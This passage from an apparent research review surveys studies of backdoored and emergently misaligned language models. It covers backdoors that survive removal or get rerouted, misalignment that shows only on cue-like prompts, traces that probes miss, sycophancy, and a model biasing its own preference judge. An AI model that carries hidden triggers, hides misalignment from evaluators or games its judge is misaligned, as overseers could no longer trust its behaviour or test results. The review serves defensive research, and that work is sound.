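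They then trained the models on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. Misalignment rose to 14.8% in the SFT model and 6.3% in the GRPO model but stayed below 2% in the PEARL model. The reasoning examples hardly changed misalignment in any of the models. PEARL's advantage was therefore much clearer for a broad fault than for a narrow one.

### Separating return from relearning

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) compared edited models with a clean one to tell a returning behaviour from a newly learned one. They studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are added weights that developers often share online, and tested defences that edit these weights directly. One edit cut attack success from 60.4% to 0% in under five seconds.

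They then trained the edited models on five examples of the backdoor behaviour. After one pass, attack success returned to 92% to 100% for most of the defences. A clean model trained on the same five examples was still at 0%, so the edited models must have kept something that helped them relearn. After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100%, so measuring only at that point could not have distinguished a suppressed backdoor from a newly learned one.

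Fu and Gao also designed an edit that passed this test, with attack success still at 0% after one pass. After two passes, it was 43% on their larger test set, compared with 100% for the clean model. They attribute this extra resistance to harmless directions they added to the adapter, which make the backdoor harder to learn. They tested this edit only on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

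Differences between datasets can also distort retraining experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), retraining on a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but mostly because response lengths differed between the datasets. When the researchers made the lengths comparable, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly.

### Normal answers to the standard questions

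Sometimes a fault seems to be gone only because the test questions no longer bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time on eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

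The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code data. The rate rose to 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. They call this conditional misalignment because it depends on cues from the training data. It works much like a backdoor, although nobody inserted it deliberately.

Extensive benign training removed nearly all of the misalignment, even on prompts that resembled the original data. The remaining rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from three models), and these were concentrated in two of the questions.

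Mixing insecure code and benign data in one training run hid far more misalignment than adding the benign data afterwards. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was given the Python instruction. The model probably learns to behave differently in the two contexts because that helps it predict both kinds of example. When the benign training comes afterwards, nothing keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour.

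Dubiński and colleagues also discuss a larger effect from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. RLHF on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Safety training that omits agent tasks may therefore leave much of the misalignment in place.

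*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports more encouraging results from models misaligned with 12 kinds of data and then realigned with 12 kinds of well-behaved data, in every combination. Misalignment was low afterwards for most kinds of realignment data, even those that had little to do with the original cause. But the researchers tested the models on a single broad set of questions, so the models could still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

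### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

One proposed defence against an unknown backdoor is to plant a second one with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent that used tools such as email and banking. The second backdoor always differed from the first in both trigger and action.

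The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of the experiments. For the other 100, the table shows what had happened to the original backdoor before the researchers began removing the second.

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the original attack had stopped | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original attack | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
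| Fully persistent | 15 |

The researchers report no attempt to bring the attack back, so "erased" means only that it had stopped. No original backdoor persisted fully when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. Apart from this pattern, they found no reliable way to predict the outcome. Changing the model that wrote the poisoned examples could reverse the result, even though the original backdoor had worked every time at first.

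The second step was to train the model to respond harmlessly to the known trigger. In one version, the model carried on with the user's task. In the other, it said it had noticed the trigger, declined the attack and then did the task. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. These 40 runs were not a representative sample because they included relatively few backdoors that had fully persisted, which may make the second step look more effective than it is.

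The researchers also planted two to four backdoors in the same model and trained away one of them. Across all tests, this reduced attack success below 5% for 52 of the 60 backdoors they had not targeted. One of the other eight still worked every time.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar effect in six models from three families. Each of the eight backdoors they studied made a model switch language, change sentiment, write in capitals or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence. To remove one, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

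In Llama 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed letter case. The same amount of training on text without triggers affected none of the backdoors, so the suppression came from teaching the model to ignore a trigger, not from ordinary forgetting.

Unlike the others, the fixed-sentence backdoors almost always kept working after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other types. To look for an explanation, they measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component in the model. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals changed the model in similar ways.

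This defence may not work as well against a real attacker. The researchers planted most of the backdoors themselves, with the same method and the same form of trigger, so these backdoors may share more of their mechanism than unrelated ones would. They did find some transfer between backdoors planted at different stages of training, which matters because a defender would have to plant the known backdoor after the attacker had planted the unknown one.

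### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Huang and colleagues trained their agents to write a fixed phrase when they noticed a trigger, so that recognising the trigger could be measured separately from acting on it. After being trained to acknowledge the trigger and decline to act on it, all three models still recognised the known trigger every time but almost never carried out the attack.

Recognising a trigger does no harm by itself, and a model may need to recognise it to refuse a triggered attack. But later training could attach a different action to that recognition. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. In six of those eight, the two triggers were of the same type and the model wrote the same phrase for both. In the other 11 cases, the original trigger set off the new action less often or not at all.

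Some of the backdoors classed as erased had also been rerouted. The model no longer wrote the phrase, but the old trigger still set off the new action. A tester who looked only for the phrase or the original attack would have missed this. Real attackers have no reason to make a model announce that it has seen a trigger, so defenders would have to look inside the model for signs that it recognises one.

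### What safety training changes inside a model

Research on the internals of safety-trained models gave early support to the idea that later training adds new behaviour without erasing the old. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which a request was unsafe only when it combined certain tasks with certain subjects, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle isn't. They then used SFT, DPO or an unlearning method to train the models to refuse unsafe requests, and checked their main findings on Llama models.

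In one study, researchers subtracted the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards to isolate what the training had changed. The change was small and acted mainly on unsafe requests, with almost no effect on safe ones. Its output went in directions that the earlier weights hardly used, which made safe and unsafe requests easier to tell apart inside the model. Successful jailbreaks produced internal activity similar to that of safe requests, so the change had little effect on them.

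The researchers could also strengthen refusals by scaling up the change, and this had little effect on how the model handled safe requests. Safety training had in effect added a mechanism for refusing some requests and left the rest of the model largely unchanged.

Refusal is a special case, however, because the model still needs the knowledge it is trained to withhold. Erasing what it knows about bombs, for example, would leave it unable to answer questions about their history. A hidden response to a trigger has no legitimate use, and removing it need not make the model less capable. The 2024 findings therefore don't show that later training must leave a backdoor in place.

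### What an internal trace can show

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) looked for traces of backdoors in models whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. Some attention heads, which pass information between words, handled both the triggers and ordinary French and German. Activity in those heads might therefore mean only that the model is processing French or German.

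A defender who relies on probes can also miss a working backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. It used probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to identify the language from the model's internal activity. Through most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal to switch was present all along and still affected the output.

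After Huang and colleagues removed a backdoor from a model, it answered a triggered prompt normally, but traces of the backdoor remained. They used a method that estimates which words each layer is making more likely, and found that words related to the trigger were still among the ten strongest at some intermediate layers.

The trace doesn't reliably show that the model has recognised the trigger, let alone that the backdoor was lying dormant and the attack could return. Before removal, words like these were also prominent when the model read a prompt without the trigger and behaved normally. The researchers also calibrated the method on their backdoor and decontamination data, which may have made such words more likely to appear.

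Realignment may also suppress emergent misalignment without erasing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal features that drive the behaviour, including a "toxic persona" feature. When a model that had been trained on insecure code was realigned using good health advice, this feature became less active but did not return to its original level. The remaining activity could mean the misalignment would be easier to restore, but it does not prove this on its own.

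Suppressing the known features is not enough either. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers trained a model on data that causes misalignment while blocking features they had linked to it. The model stayed well behaved through one pass of training but became misaligned when they trained it for longer. This happened even when they froze all the later layers, and further tests suggested that the misalignment came through other directions in the same layer as the blocked features. A model can therefore become misaligned again by a route that researchers aren't monitoring.

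A trace is better evidence when it predicts what happens after more training. Fu and Gao measured how strongly their edited adapters still responded to the trigger. This closely tracked how far the backdoor returned after one pass on the five examples, with a rank correlation of 0.986, whereas the overall size of the adapter's weights did not explain it. In their small models, the remaining response therefore indicated that the behaviour could return. To test the traces that Huang and colleagues found in a similar way, researchers would need to retrain many cleaned models and see whether those with the strongest traces regained the backdoor fastest.

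## Where biases and values come from, and how far later training moves them

Most biases in a language model are unintentional, so researchers have to work out when they arose. They usually run the same test on a model before and after each stage of training. If a bias appears in the base model and remains after post-training, the finished model inherited it. If it appears only later, post-training either created it or brought it out.

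Those last two possibilities are hard to tell apart, because base models often don't answer questions properly. Many studies instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to prepared answers. A score near zero may mean the base model has no bias, or that the test doesn't bring the bias out.

### Early signs that post-training adds biases

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested models for errors of judgment that psychologists had documented in people. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. For example, someone who takes a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 gives up $200 on average. Another is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from its premises.

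The researchers asked each question in two versions, one of which invited the error. The bias score is the difference between the two versions in how often the model picked the target answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias.

| Model | Post-training | Certainty effect | Belief bias on invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | SFT | 0.24 | 0.55 |
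| DaVinci-003 | SFT and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SFT | 0.29 | 0.31 |

A third error, in which an inferior extra option changes the choice between two others, showed no such consistent pattern. Some of the gap between the tuned and base models may come from how they were measured, because the researchers read the tuned models' written answers but scored the base models by the probabilities of candidate answers.

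Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave survey questions to Llama 2 base models and to the chat versions, which had been through SFT and RLHF. The chat models were generally less sensitive to changes of wording that sway people, such as leading questions, but more sensitive to typos and scrambled letters, which people tend to ignore. In settings where such noise affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat models.

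### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A bias that appears during SFT may come from the example answers or from something the base model had already learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping instruction datasets between models, which they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in each of the 12 resulting models.

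To test whether the biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data, the researchers checked whether models resemble each other more when they share a base or when they share a dataset. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured the distances between points. Models with different bases were about 12% further apart than models with the same base. The difference between models with different datasets and models with the same dataset was about 4%.

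Pretraining therefore mattered more, but the models did not separate cleanly by either base model or fine-tuning dataset. On a standard measure of group separation, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The order was the same for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

Chance also had a large effect on individual biases. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original fine-tuned model at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. "Pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models, including their size and architecture. The experiment included no preference training.

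The scores from before fine-tuning help reconcile this study with the 2023 one. On valid arguments, both base models had a belief bias close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After SFT on its own dataset, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models positive, so the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning made visible.

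Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out, but they did not observe that bias directly. The two models might instead differ in how they respond to SFT, without either having a latent bias beforehand.

### Stereotypes from the base model onwards

Social stereotypes show much more clearly in base models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. Their tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score measures how often the model favours the stereotyped sentence, and 50% means no overall lean.

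In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed nearly flat through midtraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the words involved often occurred together in its pretraining text.

The averages hide larger differences between kinds of stereotype. Ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had overall scores within 4 points of each other on one benchmark, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Post-training also moved some preferences in different directions in different models. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

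The researchers then tested whether post-training had changed the internal processing behind these preferences. They added noise to the word that named the person or group, such as "Italy", to disrupt the cue for the stereotype. They then copied in internal activity from an undisturbed run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the original preference returned. Activity from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true.

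This is direct evidence that post-training can leave an earlier association in place, at least in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for moral language. Base models already represented five kinds of moral concern separately, and post-training strengthened or weakened those representations but did not create them.

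But users see an assistant's written answers, not the probabilities it assigns to sentences. An assistant might decline to call Italians lazy when asked and still assign that sentence a higher probability than its opposite. Yahia and colleagues considered a benchmark that scores written answers, but the early copies often couldn't give a valid answer. The flat scores therefore show that the associations survived, but not that the finished assistant stereotypes people as often as the base model would.

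### Covert bias against a dialect

A model can describe a group politely when the group is named and still describe its members harshly when it isn't. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference training removes this kind of covert bias against speakers of African American English. In a method adapted from sociolinguistics, the model is given a tweet in African American English or a Standard American English version with the same meaning, then completes a description of the speaker. For each personality trait or job, an association score takes the ratio of its probability after the African American English version to its probability after the Standard American English version, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference, and a positive score links the trait or job to African American English.

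The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers with three methods:

- DPO.
- ORPO, which also learns from pairs of answers but needs no reference model.
- RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

Before this training, Llama 3 linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English and neutral traits to Standard American English. All three methods left that pattern largely intact. Longer training and two other preference datasets also changed it little. Mistral started with a different pattern, which DPO hardly changed. Training more easily changed biases that appeared when the prompt named a race.

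The study also claims that SFT before preference training "calcifies" biases, making them harder to change. The table shows the average change in association score after DPO, with the standard deviation.

| Measurement | DPO without SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, tweets with the same meaning | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, unrelated tweets | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
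| Traits, race named | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Jobs, tweets with the same meaning | −0.022 ± 0.074 | 0.077 ± 0.009 |
| Jobs, unrelated tweets | −0.239 ± 0.309 | 0.081 ± 0.013 |
| Jobs, race named | 0.190 ± 0.796 | −0.025 ± 0.019 |

A change of 0.175 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 19%, while 0.053 raises it by about 5%. The averages alone don't fully support the claim, because two of the six are larger with SFT. The standard deviations are much smaller with SFT in every row, and they are better evidence because an average can be close to zero when some scores rise and others fall.

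Smaller changes do not by themselves show that a prejudice is harder to remove. In the first row, both versions of the model moved towards linking traits in general with African American English, which does not separate the dialect from unfavourable traits. The claim also rests on one base model, one SFT dataset and training with LoRA.

A more basic limit is that the preference data put little pressure on the models to change. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that data about harmlessness need not fix covert bias. The general pattern persisted even when they translated about 75,000 of the examples into African American English. If both answers in a pair use the same dialect, the judge's choice carries no information about the dialect's speakers. RLHF's optimum preserves any bias the reward ignores. The experiments don't show that preference training would fail if the data penalised the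 bias directly.

Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, came closest to treating all kinds of traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them more strongly to Standard American English. The extensive post-training had apparently changed the covert bias by introducing a different one.

### Biases that base models barely show

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view, has nearly the opposite history. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue included a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier reply from the model itself. A model counted as flipping if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue pointed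 to when the cue was present.

| Model | Flips by the base model | Flips by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

The raw counts probably exaggerate the contrast, because a model can flip only on questions it could answer without the cue, and a base model may answer fewer of them. A rate avoids this problem. In OLMo 2, the one model tested after each stage, the base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it could answer and the SFT model on 57.7%, the largest change between any two stages.

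Better instruction following doesn't fully explain the effect, because it extended to cues other than the user's suggestion, the only one that resembles an instruction. To look for a hidden version of the bias in the base models, the researchers tried to predict from a base model's internal activity which questions would make its post-trained version flip. In most cases, the cue added very little to these predictions. The user's suggestion left the clearest trace, so the tendency to follow it may be partly inherited from the base model.

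None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and all had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Qwen is an exception, since its base model flipped more often than its post-trained one. Qwen's developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the exception, but they couldn't test it.

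Favouritism between countries may also come largely from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their post-trained versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed most. Its base model did not significantly favour or disfavour China, while its post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

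In six of the seven families, including all three Western ones, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. The Western models all became less favourable to China. With only seven families, six matches could be chance (p = 0.125), and no other Chinese model ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have leanings that their questions didn't reveal. Although the title attributes the bias to humans, the study doesn't identify which part of post-training caused the shifts, and other models may have written some of the data.

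There is contrary evidence on domestic politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the stances in training data correlated strongly with models' stances. The correlation was present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

Most of the change in sycophancy came with SFT, but preference training can also create a bias. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless request and a harmful one, cut off just before the result. A neutral predictor would give each outcome a 50% chance. Base models came close to this, but a post-trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the harmless outcome about 83%.

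Nguyen then traced this lean through two versions of OLMo that went through the same training stages. In the ordinary assistant, the lean was absent after SFT and rose sharply during DPO. In the version built for long reasoning, it never appeared. The assistant's preference data compared chat answers, while the reasoning version's data compared strong and weak reasoning. This suggests that the lean came from the content of the preference pairs rather than from DPO itself. Developers want an assistant to prefer harmless tasks, but they had no reason to want it to mispredict coin flips.

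### Which biases are inherited

Post-trained models appear to inherit stereotypes and word associations from pretraining, including associations between a dialect and certain traits. Models learn these because they help predict text, and ordinary post-training puts little pressure on them to unlearn them. Sycophancy seems to be mostly a product of post-training. Base models are not trained to please a user, and SFT teaches them to build their answers around what the user has written.

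Fine-tuning often brings out cognitive biases, but the base model influences their direction. The evidence on political and national leanings is mixed. The political study found a link in base models, while the geopolitical study found little before post-training.

Differences in method may explain some of this division. The studies that found inherited biases mostly compared the probabilities of prepared words or sentences, which a base model handles well. The sycophancy study counted the answers models chose when given prompts in a chat format, which may be unfamiliar to a base model. A stronger comparison would test stereotypes and sycophancy in the same way at every stage of training.

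How a developer can fix a bias depends on where it came from. If SFT created the bias, the developer can look for the cause in a few million examples, although filtering those examples has its own problems. If the model inherited the bias from pretraining, the developer has to train against it deliberately during post-training.

### How SFT sets a model's stances

Studies of expressed values look at the stances a model takes in its own words. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT mostly sets these stances, based on two datasets that teach general helpfulness rather than politics. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer's stance, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of its judgments in a sample of 100.

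WildChat contains real conversations with an older OpenAI model that often avoided taking sides, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. After SFT on WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. After SFT on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. A developer who chooses a dataset for unrelated reasons can therefore still give a model political stances.

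Preference training on standard data had smaller effects, though some were still sizable. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use a reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
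| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The researchers wanted to widen what they call the "value gap" between preferred and rejected answers, so they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer one side or the other.

The results depended on the algorithm as well as the data. When the pairs favoured support, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. PPO barely changed the stance in either case. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts. Even a wide value gap therefore doesn't guarantee that preference training will change a model's stance.

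### Reversing a preference the model already has

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well each kind of training removes an existing preference. They chose survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each version further on new mixtures of the two parties' answers.

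A second round of SFT could balance any of the models if 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the more extreme ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced. When the training included GRPO, some of the models stayed unbalanced with every mixture of answers.

The training objectives help explain the difference. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its data, so balanced data moves the model towards balance. With DPO, if half the pairs favour each side, the optimal margin is zero, which leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. GRPO gets little signal when a model has an extreme preference, because the model's sampled answers are nearly always the same.

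The study also provides a good test of suppression, because the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on the other party's answers. Among models trained in three stages, those that had started out Republican before later training made them Democratic switched 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for those that had been Democratic from the start. With two training stages the gap was smaller, at 37% against 26%. The Republican preference was easier to bring back than to teach to a model that had never had it, which suggests that later training had partly suppressed it. Some of the gap may also have arisen because the converted models may have been less firmly Democratic before this fine-tuning.

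The subject of later training matters as well as the method. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used midtraining to give models compassion for animals, then post-trained them on either coding or general helpfulness. The helpfulness training weakened that compassion, although nobody intended it to. On English test questions, the helpfulness models scored 32 percentage points lower for compassion than the coding models. The gap was 26 points in other languages, even though all the post-training data was in English.

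### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used small open models and short training runs. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from 2026, covers two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained models only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

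The two versions scored similarly across the safety tests. The tests measured how often the models made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, recognised that they were being tested, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones and cheated on a programming task. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 prompts from real users. They were surprised to conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety properties.

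Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. The automated graders also probably raised many false alarms on the users' prompts. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and the report doesn't include the models' scores before SFT.

Another reader suggested that the company's post-training team may be bad at reinforcement learning for safety, or that the tests may miss the properties that reinforcement learning does change. Nothing in the report rules out either possibility. If the rewards barely depended on these behaviours, the scores would stay the same however powerful the method was.

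The result is still useful to a developer because it describes reinforcement learning as a leading company practised it. The team could find out whether the weakness lay in the method or in how it was used by training the SFT-only models again with rewards that give these behaviours heavy weight, then repeating the tests.

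## How faults at one stage feed the next

Most of the researchers discussed so far planted or measured one fault and then checked what later training did to it. But the stages of training are linked. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, collect preference data on answers written by the model being trained, and train new models on text from older ones. A fault can pass through each of these links and may grow as it does.

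### Persistence, amplification and reactivation

Suppose the rhyming model answers 40% of dated questions in verse. If the rate is still about 40% after the next stage of training, the fault has persisted. If the rate rises to 80%, that stage has amplified the fault. If the rate falls to zero after one stage and returns to 40% after another, the later stage has reactivated the fault.

Faults compound when they do more damage together than any of them does alone. A full test of two faults needs four models: one with neither fault, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

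Poisoning two stages can have additive or complementary effects. If poisoning the SFT data raises the rhyming rate by 20 points, poisoning the preference data raises it by 30, and doing both raises it by 50, the effects are additive. If each alone raises the rate by almost nothing but the two together raise it by 80 points, the effects are complementary. A developer who tests each stage separately would find nothing wrong in the complementary case, even though the same tests would reveal a problem in the additive one.

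A fault that only persists is not compounding, because nothing gets worse. Amplification comes closest, but a single fault can grow without a second one. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, for example, clean reinforcement learning made a rewarded hidden behaviour far more common. Reactivation counts as compounding only if a second fault brings the behaviour back.

Liu and colleagues found that an old preference could return without a second fault. They took models that later training had switched from Republican to Democratic answers and scaled down the weight changes from the last stage. In models with two training stages, 59% of the Democratic answers became Republican, compared with 1% in models that had been Democratic throughout. Some return is expected, since scaling down the changes partly undoes the last stage, but the old preference was evidently still easy to restore.

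### A judge with the same lean

A reward model may keep the leanings of the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues looked for such leanings in ten leading open reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

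The researchers then used word lists from psychology to compare two kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). As answers for the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about two-fifths of a standard deviation, which the researchers call a medium effect.

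Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while those for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

The underlying language models showed the same difference, both before and after their developers' post-training. Christian and colleagues also compared each of seven Llama models, which varied in size and version, with each of three sizes of Gemma. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

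Different developers had trained the ten reward models in different ways, so the researchers also trained their own with identical data and settings. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap in agency and communion rankings was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed.

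In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, the gap shrank as the data grew, and it had largely closed by roughly 100,000 pairs. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the others after 100,000 pairs. An outside team's Llama and Gemma reward models also still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a technique designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

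This is good evidence that reward models inherit leanings. Christian and colleagues did not go on to train a language model on the scores, so they did not test whether the leanings compound. We can predict the result from the optimum of RLHF, which multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a base model favours answers about freedom over answers about love by 2 to 1. With a neutral reward model, the odds stay at 2 to 1. If the reward model comes from the same base and scores freedom half a point higher, then at β = 0.5 the odds become about 5.4 to 1, and freedom's share rises from 67% to 84%.

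The KL penalty can't correct this, because it pulls the model towards a reference model with the same lean. A reward model from a different family might offset the lean or add another. It's also hard to tell from one-word answers how strongly the lean would affect the score of a long answer, much of which depends on helpfulness and accuracy.

### Biased answers that are also better answers

A language model can also corrupt its judge during training. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe how this can make an unwanted bias grow even if no judge likes the bias:

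1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the answers that contain the bias happen to be more helpful and less harmful.
2. A judge who cares only about quality picks the best and worst answers.
3. The label records which answer won but not the reason, so the preference data favour the bias along with the quality.
4. A reward model trained on these labels gives higher scores for the bias itself.
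5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and the bias spreads.

To test this, the researchers chose a harmless bias, mentioning AI needlessly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to prompts containing a common trigger phrase with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

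Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. But when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 itself preferred the one without the mention 79.4% of the time.

People labelled the answers in much the same way. Twenty participants each chose the best and worst answers for 50 prompts. In 36.05% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 1.31%.

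The reward model learned the bias as a separate feature. In new pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time. After PPO or DPO, the language model's bias rate rose from 0.194 to 1.00, so every answer in the test mentioned AI. Its answers also won more often against the original model's, so a developer tracking only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

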